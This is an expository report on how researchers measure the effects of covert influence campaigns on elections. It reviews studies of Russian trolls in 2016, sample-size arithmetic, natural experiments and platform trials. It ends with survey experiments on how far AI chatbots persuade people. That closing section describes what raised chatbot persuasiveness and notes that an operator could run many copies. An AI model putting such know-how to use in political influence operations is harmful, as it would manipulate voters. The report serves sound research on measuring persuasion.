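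This calculation assumes that Twitter users made up the same share of Wisconsin's voters as of the country's adults, and that none of them passed the message on to a spouse or friend who wasn't on Twitter. There is some room for error, because the upper bound would reach the state's margin only if Twitter users were at least about half of Wisconsin's voters. The calculation also assumes that the tweets had no more effect in the three decisive states than elsewhere. This is harder to check, because those states cast about a tenth of the national vote, so only about 150 of the respondents are likely to have lived there.

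The same arithmetic gives a different result for Facebook, which about 3.5 times as many Americans used as Twitter. Nobody has run a comparable test on Facebook, because outside researchers had no comparable data. If its users had been affected by as much as 0.78 points, the shift across the electorate would be about 0.57 points and the change in margin about 1.15, enough to flip all three states. This calculation isn't evidence that Facebook posts had such an effect, but it shows that a limit on the effect of tweets can't be applied to the IRA's work as a whole. Jack Holmes, a writer at *Esquire*, made the complaint more sharply, according to CJR, by comparing the study to examining a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi.

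### Contact with trolls in late 2017

The IRA also wanted Americans to dislike one another more, and an earlier study measured that effect more directly. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov had interviewed them twice, in October and November 2017, for an unrelated experiment. Twitter later gave the researchers the identifiers of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could see which respondents had come into contact with one between the two interviews.

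The researchers measured six outcomes. Two measured hostility, by asking how warmly respondents felt towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100 and whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues. Two measured ideology, through a seven-point scale and a set of ten political statements. The last two, taken from Twitter, were how many political accounts each person followed and what share of those accounts belonged to the person's own side. Contact with the trolls had no significant association with any of the six.

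Nineteen percent of respondents had some contact with an IRA account, but only people whose first contact came between the two interviews gave a clean before-and-after measurement. That left 44 people for the main comparison, against 1,106 who had no contact. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss an effect thirty times as large as the one from the issue advertisements.

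Bail and colleagues knew this and ran a second comparison using YouGov's older records, which covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people with some contact. This comparison, which also tested whether two or three contacts had more effect than one, found no effect either. But YouGov had asked only one question consistently over that period, a five-point scale of political ideology, and few people change their answer to it.

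The study probably also placed some exposed people in the group without contact. When Twitter suspended the trolls, it also deleted other users' retweets of them, so the researchers couldn't see when a respondent's friend had retweeted a troll. Based on a sensitivity analysis, they judged that the missing retweets were unlikely to matter, partly because retweets were much rarer than mentions. But in the 2016 timelines, Russian tweets arrived mainly through retweets by ordinary accounts. If that was still true in 2017, the two groups differed less in what they saw than they appeared to, and any real effect would look smaller.

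By late 2017 there were also fewer IRA accounts to be exposed to, because Twitter's suspensions earlier that year had cut the number regularly active from about 300 a day to about 100. The study did not measure voting, so it can't be used as evidence about the 2016 result.

The more useful finding in the study by Bail and colleagues is that the best predictor of contact with trolls was the share of a person's political accounts that leaned the same way as the person. Interest in politics and frequent use of Twitter came next. Even among people with some contact, interactions with trolls made up only 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls mostly reached people who were already polarised and could not become much more so. The 2016 data show the same pattern in a different sample a year earlier, which makes this finding more credible than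 either null result alone.

### Two studies that did find something

*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) followed a much broader set of Twitter users for longer and found significant differences in how often they tweeted and in the sentiment of their tweets after IRA accounts contacted them. According to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, however, the researchers themselves call these findings correlational. Trolls had reason to contact people who were becoming more active, and political talk grows more frequent and more heated as an election approaches. Either would produce such differences without any influence from the trolls.

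A 2019 study from the University of Tennessee drew more attention. The researchers compared the popularity of more than 700,000 English-language IRA tweets with Trump's poll numbers over time, and found that every 25,000 retweets were associated with a rise of about one percent in his polling. According to The Washington Post, NBC News said in its headline that Russian propaganda "may really have helped Trump".

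Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase* (2019) argued that the same data could also accurately be described as pro-Trump tweets getting more attention as Trump gained Republican support and the election drew near. Two quantities that both rise during a campaign will be correlated whether or not either affects the other. The study it criticized also had no information about individuals, so it couldn't show that the people who saw the tweets were the people who changed their views. Since most Russian tweets went to a small group of committed Republicans, it is hard to see how the tweets could have raised Trump's support across the whole electorate.

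### What a comparison of users cannot detect

Both survey-based studies compare people exposed to the trolls' posts with people who weren't, a design that can miss some effects.

The estimate depends on how well the researchers know who saw which tweets. The 2016 count is an upper limit on the number of tweets seen, but not on their effect. If many people in the exposed group never scrolled down to a Russian tweet, the estimated effect will be smaller than the effect on those who did. In the interview with Hendrix, Tucker answers that exposure was so concentrated that the count probably still separates people who saw many of the tweets from people who saw none. This is a fair point about the fifteen heaviest recipients, but it is less persuasive about the hundreds of people who received only a handful of tweets each.

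Exposure also wasn't random, and comparing people with their earlier selves only partly corrects for that. Suppose a voter warmed to Trump over the summer for reasons of her own, then began following pro-Trump accounts and received Russian tweets through them. Her score would be +1 and her exposure high, and the regression would attribute her earlier change to the tweets. This error would make the trolls look more effective than they were, so it probably doesn't explain a null result. The ceiling among committed Republicans would make them look less effective. No one knows the size of either error, so Eady and colleagues describe their results as associations.

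Comparing people who had Russian tweets in their timelines with people who did not would miss effects that reached both groups. If a newspaper quoted a troll's tweet or a television programme discussed it, people in either group might hear about it. For example, several members of Trump's campaign and family cited or retweeted @TEN_GOP, an account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and had more than 150,000 followers. The study captured those retweets when they appeared in respondents' timelines, but not news stories about them or copies on Facebook. It also did not cover the sharing of images and videos beyond the posts themselves. Tucker cautions that any effect one famous tweet might have had through a single night's news has to be weighed against every other story the same people saw during a campaign lasting many months.

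The largest omission from these studies is the material that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and published. It reached voters mainly through newspapers and television, and almost everyone who followed the election heard about it.

### The case that the hacked emails mattered

The fullest argument that Russia helped elect Trump is *Cyberwar: How Russian Hackers and Trolls Helped Elect a President* (2018), by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. She gave a shorter version in a lecture, *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* (2019). She told PBS NewsHour in November 2018 that it was highly probable, though not certain, that Russia changed the outcome, which is a weaker claim than the book's subtitle might suggest. She also said the case that the trolls had reached the right voters in the three decisive states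 was tentative.

Jamieson's argument rests on the balance of news coverage. Undecided voters tend to judge candidates on whatever is in the news. In studies of the 2000 and 2008 elections, she and her colleagues found that a candidate who receives more negative coverage than the other is likely to lose some support. These losses are small but can be enough to decide a close race. In 2016, as many as one prospective voter in eight was still undecided shortly before election day.

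On the afternoon of October 7, 2016, US intelligence and security officials announced that the Russian government had directed the hacking of Americans' emails. At about 4:05 p.m. the *Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted of grabbing women. At 4:32 WikiLeaks released the first emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. Jamieson argues that the emails pushed the officials' announcement out of the news and gave reporters a Clinton scandal to set against the tape. Google searches for WikiLeaks held up in the following weeks while interest in the tape faded.

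In her account, reporters helped by calling the emails "leaks" from WikiLeaks rather than property stolen by Russia. Coverage of Clinton then turned more negative before October 28, when FBI director James Comey disclosed that his agency was again looking into Clinton's use of a private email server. Nobody stole and published the Trump campaign's emails, so Trump faced nothing comparable.

Jamieson notes that Clinton lost the presidency by 78,000 votes in three states, the sum of Trump's margins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. About 39,000 people switching from Trump to Clinton, in the right proportions, would have changed the result. Nearly 14 million people voted in those states, so if one in eight was undecided late in the campaign, 39,000 is a little over 2 percent of the undecided. A story that led the news for weeks could quite plausibly have had an effect that small, and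 no survey of ordinary size could detect it.

Tucker (2020), in *The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016*, accepts much of this, including that the hacked emails may have changed the media narrative in the last weeks. But he sees little room for the trolls to have had an effect. He argues that most Americans had decided how to vote before the campaign began, that IRA posts were a minute part of what anyone read, and that many of the posts linked to national and local news already in circulation. He thinks the posts may have tipped a few individuals but doubts that they tipped thousands, let alone tens of thousands in particular states.

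The two scholars disagree mostly about the trolls. Jamieson points to how the trolls chose their targets. Of the 40 IRA advertisements on Facebook that passed 10,000 impressions in October 2016, 28 were aimed at Black Americans, as were 27 of the 28 that passed it in November. This evidence comes from Facebook, which the 2016 survey didn't cover, and concerns a group that the heavily exposed Twitter users did not represent. It is good evidence of whom the IRA hoped to influence, but it doesn't show whether the advertisements affected turnout. Nobody has compared turnout among Black voters who saw them with turnout among similar voters who didn't.

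The argument about the stolen emails has a different weakness because nearly everyone heard about them, so researchers have no unexposed group for comparison. They must rely on timing instead, but several things happened at once. Gilmour's *Here's how much WikiLeaks hurt Clinton* summarises an analysis by the polling site FiveThirtyEight in which two stories dominated October, the stolen emails and the FBI's investigation of Clinton's server. Both concerned Clinton and emails, so many voters may not have distinguished them.

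Polls help only a little. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, in a report quoted by Hot Air (2017), found that October 28, the date of Comey's letter, fell at roughly the midpoint of Clinton's slide. Because the decline began before the letter, it is hard to blame on the letter. The decline fits Jamieson's account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Republicans who had recoiled from the tape gradually returned to their party. Nobody knows what news would have run without the stolen emails. Reporters might have covered Trump's conduct instead, as Jamieson supposes, or they might have covered Clinton's server.

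Another reply is that the emails can't have done much, because the whole campaign barely moved the popular vote from what the state of the country predicted. The *New York Journal of Books*' review of *Cyberwar* notes that Clinton won 51.1 percent of the votes cast for the two main candidates, and estimates that the campaign's total effect was about a third of a point. But that is a net figure. The tape could have taken two points from Trump and the emails two from Clinton, and the total would still be close to zero. Forecasts based on underlying conditions also commonly miss by more than a third of a point, so one event's contribution can't be inferred from a gap that small. And a third of a point of vote share is two-thirds of a point of margin, nearly as much as the 0.72 points by which Trump won Pennsylvania.

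## Choosing a research design that can detect a small effect

A shift of a third of a percentage point can decide a close election, and none of the studies of Russia's troll accounts had enough people to detect one reliably. Researchers can calculate beforehand how many people a study needs, and readers can use the same calculation to check whether a published study had enough.

### How many people a comparison needs

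To compare voters who saw a campaign's posts with similar voters who didn't, as in the Adams and Baker example, researchers need this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, d is the effect the researchers want to detect, written as a fraction, so 0.7 percentage points is 0.007, and p is the share of voters who would choose the candidate without the campaign. The product p(1 − p) measures how much individual votes vary, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the race is even. The 2 is there because both groups contribute chance variation. The 1.96 limits false alarms to a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the campaign had no effect. The 0.84 sets the statistical power, which is the probability of a significant result when the true effect is as large as d, to the usual 80 percent.

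In an even race, the numerator is 3.92. To detect an effect of 0.7 points, about the largest gain for Trump among Twitter users that is consistent with Eady and colleagues' data, researchers need 80,000 people in each group. To detect an effect of 0.2 points, which across the electorate would have been enough to decide Michigan in 2016, they need 980,000. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample. A survey of 1,500 people split into equal halves can reliably detect only effects of about seven points or more.

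Significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate the effect. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 4.4 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.7 points, any significant result in the right direction is at least six times too large. A dramatic effect in a small study is therefore suspect even if the researchers made no mistakes.

The cheapest way to reduce the required sample is to ask people how they intend to vote before the campaign reaches them. Most people vote as they said they would, so researchers can subtract what the earlier answer predicts and compare only what is left. This reduces the required sample by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two answers. If the correlation is 0.9, the sample shrinks by 81 percent, so the 80,000 falls to 15,200 and the 980,000 to about 186,000. If it is 0.5, the sample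 shrinks by only 25 percent. The correlation is likely to be lowest among undecided voters, whom a campaign has the best chance of moving.

The sample a study needs also depends on how many voters the campaign reached. If a campaign reached a tenth of voters and shifted the whole result by 0.2 points, it must have shifted the people it reached by two points, and detecting two points takes only 9,800 people per group. But the people it reached are hard to find, and a random panel would need about 54,000 members to include enough of them. If errors in recording who was exposed halve the measured effect, the study needs four times as many people.

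The smallest effect a published study can reliably detect is 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its estimate), or about 0.7 times the full width of its 95 percent confidence interval.

### Time series

A time series is a quantity measured repeatedly, such as a candidate's polling average. Comparing two time series requires no survey panel and little help from a platform. Ruck and colleagues at the University of Tennessee used this design to link every 25,000 retweets of Russian trolls to a rise of about one percent in Trump's polling. According to their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, they used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past values of both. Retweets helped predict the polls one week later, but the polls did not help predict retweets.

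That one-way pattern is evidence against trolls getting more retweets because Trump was already rising in the polls, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Twitter users react to a speech or a scandal within minutes, while a polling firm spends days on interviews before it publishes. If one event raised both the retweets and Trump's poll numbers, the retweets would rise first even if no tweet changed anyone's mind. One of the main spikes in both came around the Republican convention, and Reason points out that nearly all candidates gain support after their nomination.

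The researchers were more cautious than the headlines about their work. They described their test as one of "prediction, not causality", and they adjusted for the popularity of Trump's own tweets but lacked a good measure of domestic news coverage. They also thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets could move one percent of the electorate by themselves. One percent of American adults is about 2.4 million people, so each retweet would have had to win over nearly a hundred people. A useful check would be to repeat the analysis with retweets of ordinary Americans who supported Trump. If those predicted the polls equally well, the troll retweets probably just reflected a general rise in attention.

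### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their politics. In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel found that Russian trolls' English-language tweets fell by about 35 percent on Russian holidays, most of which are ordinary days in America. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the 2016 election was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays than on nearby days, and the Democrats' chance was higher by about the same amount. American holidays made no difference to the odds.

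This is a clever idea, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only 15 holidays. The 315 days in the analysis are 15 windows of 21 days each, and some of the windows overlap, since May 1 and May 9 are both Russian holidays. At least six of the 15 holidays fell before Trump entered the race in June 2015, when the trolls could hardly have been helping his candidacy. The researchers found no detectable effect when they tried the same test on odds for the 2020 election, though they had only eight holidays, all very early in that contest.

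The outcome measure is a bigger problem, because a betting price records what traders think will happen and can move without changing anyone's vote. For trolling to explain the dip, traders would have had to react within a day to the absence of a third of the troll tweets, then change their minds again when the trolls returned to work. Gradual persuasion would leave no such dip, so this design would miss the kind of effect that most people worry about. Almond and his colleagues declined to calculate an effect per tweet, because trolls on Facebook and Instagram presumably took the same days off. They called their result consistent with successful interference. Their school, Columbia SIPA (2022), went further, announcing that the study suggested the trolls had influenced the election in Trump's direction.

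Television provides a stronger natural experiment. Russian broadcasts cross the border into Ukraine, and terrain determines which towns and villages get a good signal. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places that could receive Russian television with neighbouring places that could not, using precinct results and a survey from Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian candidates and parties, and the survey suggested that it changed attitudes as well as getting existing supporters to vote.

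The gain came from viewers who already leaned towards Russia and moved further that way. Viewers hostile to Russia either did not move or moved against it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a broadcast moves sympathetic voters two points towards a candidate and hostile voters one point away. The candidate gains 0.8 points if 60 percent of voters are sympathetic, but loses 0.1 if only 30 percent are. The area near the border had a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates, so its result can't be applied to the rest of Ukraine, let alone to other countries. An average effect close to zero can also hide two groups moving in opposite directions.

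The same design found a large effect in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when about three-quarters of the population could receive the only national channel independent of the government. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimated that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points.

These findings are compatible with the null results for troll accounts, because television takes up far more of people's attention. According to openDemocracy, the Russian channel Rossiya 1 reached almost 19 percent of Ukrainians each week in 2012, and still reached about 9 percent after Ukraine banned it from cable networks. The typical Twitter user in 2016 received hardly any Russian tweets. Ukrainians were also voting just after their president had abandoned office and Russia had annexed Crimea, so many had to reconsider their loyalties.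 The television studies show that a foreign or opposition broadcaster can change votes in unsettled times when many people can watch it regularly. Social media offers few comparable experiments, because a post available in one town is usually available in the next.

### Randomised trials of ordinary campaigning

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the message, so the two groups differ only by luck. Nobody has run such a trial of a covert campaign on an electorate, but political campaigns have run many on their own leaflets, phone calls and visits. Those trials give a sense of what open, well-funded persuasion achieves.

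Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments and added nine of their own. In the existing experiments conducted within two months of a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in every 800 contacted, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to +0.55 percentage points. They conclude that the best estimate is zero. By the rule above, though, an interval that wide corresponds to a smallest detectable effect of about 0.6 points, so even the pooled trials would probably miss a real effect of 0.2 points.

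One set of canvassing experiments shows how a placebo can reduce the number of people a study needs. Canvassers from a national organisation visited voters who had already answered a long online survey about their views. Some voters heard a persuasive script and others heard a placebo script that opened in the same way. The researchers then surveyed only the people who had answered the door. Without the placebo, they would have had to compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never heard a script. If one person in five answers the door, the measured effect shrinks to a fifth, and the study needs 25 times as many people as it would if everyone answered. With the placebo, canvassers need to try only five times as many. Even so, the pooled result of the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign had a standard error of about one point, so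 it could reliably detect only effects of nearly three points or more.

The timing of a measurement can matter as much as the size of the sample. In 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points in late August, but the gain had disappeared by election day. Campaign mail in a set of state legislative races also worked when researchers measured the effect immediately, months before the vote, but the effect had faded by a later survey. The same mail sent close to the election had no significant effect. A study that tests people minutes after they see a post can therefore be right about the immediate effect and still badly overstate the effect on votes.

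Campaigns had more success where voters had no party labels to guide them. In ballot measure elections, the average effect of contact was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. An influence campaign may therefore have a larger effect in a referendum than in a contest between two established parties, and a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

### Trials of advertisements and platforms

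Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people. They found small average effects on how people rated the candidates and how they planned to vote. The effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states and elsewhere, which weakens the argument that small averages hide large effects on particular groups. But a simple experiment that split 34,000 people in half could reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 percentage points or more, and differences between subgroups are harder to detect than the overall effect. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, count the study among many that have found limited effects from political advertising.

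In a much larger test, a campaign advertised on social media for eight months to voters it considered persuadable. The experiment covered two million people and found small effects on turnout that differed between groups of voters. Trials can reach this size because American states keep public records of who voted, so researchers can measure turnout without surveying anyone. Those records don't show which candidate a person chose, so researchers still have to ask people how they voted.

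Platforms can run the largest trials. *Social influence and political mobilization* randomised messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 congressional elections. It estimated that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, about 0.1 percent of the users in the trial, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received the message. A trial that only compared recipients with non-recipients would have missed most of the effect. It would also have underestimated the direct effect, because some of those 280,000 people would have been in the comparison group.

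*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports one of several trials that Meta and a group of outside academics ran together before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform. A random 27 percent got $150 for staying off for the six weeks before election day, and the rest got $25 for staying off for one week. Leaving either platform had an effect close to zero on polarisation, belief that the election was legitimate, opinions of the candidates and turnout. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

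That last result shows the limits of even a very large experiment. By the formula, the Facebook experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 points in vote share, or about one point if a baseline question had a correlation of 0.9 with the final vote. The participants were also unusual, since fewer than one in 500 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main analysis. A person who leaves Facebook gives up everything on it, including friends' posts, news, advertising and any trolls, so the trial can't show the effect of any one of them alone.

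Other trials in the project changed only part of what people saw. One, for six weeks, replaced all political advertisements in people's feeds with other advertisements. According to Simon and Altay, it found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, participation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics, with no measurable change in eight attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists another, which found that reshares, the main way Russian tweets spread in 2016, had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

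These trials suggest a way to test a covert campaign directly. A platform that discovers a network could hide its posts from a random half of users for a few weeks before deleting it, then compare turnout in the two halves. But the platform would knowingly leave the other half exposed, and many people would object to that more strongly than to an experiment with advertisements.

### Tracking what people see without the platform

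A newer design does not depend on the platforms. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) used an app that works like an ad blocker but records advertisements instead of hiding them. About 13,500 Americans used it in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified 59,771 Facebook advertisements that urged people not to vote, gave false voting information, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked a candidate from the viewer's own side. All came from sponsors, including the IRA, that had not reported their activities to the authorities. The researchers then matched the participants to public voting records.

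After adjustment for 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.9 percent among people who had seen such an advertisement and 67.8 percent among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 points. The gap was much larger, about 17 points, among non-White voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states. This study is the closest anyone has come to testing whether the IRA's advertisements to Black Americans kept people from voting, although it combines advertisements from many sponsors and groups all non-White voters together. It also has advantages over the Twitter studies, because the app recorded the advertisements people received and the voting records don't depend on memory or honesty.

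The study by Kim and colleagues still isn't strong evidence that the advertisements reduced turnout. Its standard error is about 0.7 points, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 1.9 points, almost exactly the size of the effect it found. The subgroup estimates rest on fewer people and are more likely to be exaggerated. The researchers argue that people can't choose which advertisements they receive, which removes one source of bias. But a sponsor who wants to discourage voting has good reason to target people who already seem unlikely to vote. Adjusting for the 35 characteristics removes this bias only to the extent that they capture what the advertisers knew. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared the exposed group with people who had seen only other political advertisements, or no political advertisements.

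Kim and colleagues also translate the gap into about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86 percent of roughly 250 million people, about the whole adult population, so the figure would be right only if every adult had seen one of the advertisements. The correct figure is the gap multiplied by the number of people exposed.

### Access to platform data

The choice of design often depends on what the platforms allow. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. Repeating Eady and colleagues' study would be much harder and more expensive today.

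European Union law has moved in the other direction. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request private data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, including to elections, and the detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But this right of access covers only research on risks within the EU, and it doesn't oblige platforms to run experiments. A researcher may therefore learn who saw a campaign's posts but have no randomly chosen group to compare them with.

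Trials inside a platform also need safeguards, since the company has a stake in the result. In the 2020 project, Meta could not block publication, the academics had the final say over the analysis, and the researchers registered their plan before they had the data. But Meta still drew the sample and supplied the platform records. Researchers who use tracking apps are more independent, but they have to recruit every participant themselves, and few academic teams can find the hundreds of thousands of people needed to detect a small effect.

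### The designs compared

The figures in the last column of this table are 2.8 standard errors where the researchers published enough to calculate that, and come from the sample-size formula for the trials on platforms. The figure for the Twitter panel comes from its 90 percent interval for the vote. That figure is lower than the seven points for a simple survey of that size because the researchers knew whom each person had preferred in April.

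| Design | Example | What it can miss or confuse | Smallest effect it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | Troll retweets and Trump's polls | Any event that moved both | None that it can attribute to the campaign |
| Natural experiment over time | Russian holidays and betting odds | Slow persuasion, and any change in votes that traders don't notice | About 1 point in the chance of winning, which is not a vote share |
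| Natural experiment by place | Russian television in Ukraine | Effects on people elsewhere, and campaigns that reach every place equally | Unclear, though the Russian version found 8.9 points |
| Survey panel linked to feeds | Russian tweets in 2016 | Effects that spread beyond the platform, and differences between people who did and didn't follow political accounts | About 1.6 points among Twitter users |
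| Tracking app matched to voting records | Voter suppression advertisements in 2016 | The advertisers' reasons for choosing their targets, and which candidate people voted for | About 1.9 points of turnout |
| Pooled field trials | Campaign mail, calls and visits | The effect of a whole campaign, since each trial adds only a few messages | About 0.6 points |
| Account deactivation | Six weeks off Facebook in 2020 | The effect of any one kind of content | About 2.2 points, or 1 point with a very good baseline question |
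| Very large trial with voting records | One million people in each group | Which candidate people voted for, and effects on friends | About 0.2 points of turnout |

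## Measuring how far AI persuades people who see or talk to it

All the campaigns in those studies predate today's language models. The evidence on AI comes almost entirely from survey experiments, in which researchers have volunteers read a message or talk to a chatbot and then measure how far their opinions move. These experiments estimate the effect per person exposed, under conditions that favour the persuader.

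### The standard experiment

Participants first state an opinion, such as how much they agree with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to a persuasive message or conversation, or to a placebo unrelated to the issue. Participants give their opinion again immediately afterwards, and in the better studies researchers ask once more weeks or months later.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' later answers, adjusted for their first answers. Suppose both groups average 40 at first, and afterwards the chatbot group averages 52 and the placebo group 43. The effect is nine points, because the chatbot group rose by twelve and people rose by three even with the placebo. They may have done so because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

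A placebo removes more of these side effects the closer it is to the real treatment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the placebo group watched an unrelated video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the placebo group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, which also cancels out any effect of enjoying the chat.

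Researchers report results in "points", but they use the word for two measures. Hackenburg and colleagues mean the shift in average agreement on the 0-to-100 scale, while Chen and colleagues mostly mean the change in the share of people who support the policy. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the scale becomes a new supporter, but someone who moves from 10 to 40 does not, despite shifting three times as far. Ten points in one study may therefore be a larger or smaller change than ten points in another.

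### Why ratings of persuasiveness mislead

Asking people how persuasive a message is would be far cheaper than measuring whether it changes their opinions. OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it judged its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues call this a methodological flaw, because ratings seldom correlate with measured changes in opinion. According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, favourable ratings often accompany real persuasion, but improving the ratings doesn't necessarily change anyone's attitude.

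Readers' ratings of an essay don't necessarily show whether it changed their opinions. Suppose a voter who already favours a higher minimum wage gives an essay arguing for it nine out of ten. Her opinion hardly changes, because she agreed from the start. An opponent gives the same essay three out of ten but becomes slightly less hostile to the policy. The essay persuaded only the opponent, and the average of the two ratings would not show that. In research that Chen and colleagues cite, political practitioners were also poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public.

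### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot argued to one group that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The researchers chose this video because it had worked well in earlier research. Support for the policy rose by about 13 points in both groups and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, with no detectable difference between the chatbot and the teacher at either time. It also made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

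The second experiment used a newer model, three issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage over the advertisements, which did slightly better on a finer scale of agreement. This result is stronger than a comparison with another study's figures because the researchers tested the chatbot and the advertisements in the same experiment.

Newer models have since persuaded people more than a video or an advertisement did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, four of the models raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The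 second comparison is weaker because the advertisement's effect comes from the researchers' 2025 experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. A technical fault had left the advertisement blank in the new experiment.

The improvement may not all come from better models. The chatbot wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation in the 2025 experiments and 614 to 757 in the 2026 experiments. The instructions to the chatbots also changed. The 2026 experiments had no follow-up, so they can't show whether the newer models' larger effects last any longer.

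These experiments all concern policies, but Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in a December 2025 Nature paper on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a brief chat moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less. Petrova (2025) adds in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that chatbots often outperformed television advertisements. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the advertisements were tested in earlier experiments with other participants.

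Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effects may not carry over to a real campaign. They could be larger there, because people who expect persuasion tend to resist it and a covert account would give no warning. They could also be smaller, because these volunteers had agreed to listen.

A conversation with an AI probably changes people's opinions on policy more than it would change their votes between two established parties. Ordinary campaign contact also had a much larger effect in ballot measure elections than in general elections.

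### Chatbots and skilled persuaders

The strongest test of AI against human persuaders is Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), which covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The conversations in the first three experiments were about UK policies. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a program. The human persuaders, who included four world champion debaters, competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

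| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points of agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Championship debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
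| The same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The highest estimated effect for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

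The result for the slowed-down AI is often the better guide to influence campaigns, because accounts that pose as ordinary users mostly write short posts and replies, with little room for the long answers that gave the AI its lead. Even so, an AI that matches a coached debating champion is a strong persuader, and an operator could run many copies at once.

### What raised persuasion, and what it cost in accuracy

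*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest comparison of models. It covers more than 91,000 conversations in which people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models.

In the same study, giving the model personal information about its partner added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently in the later stages. With extra training, a small open model matched the weaker of those two versions, so an operator doesn't need access to the best commercial model.

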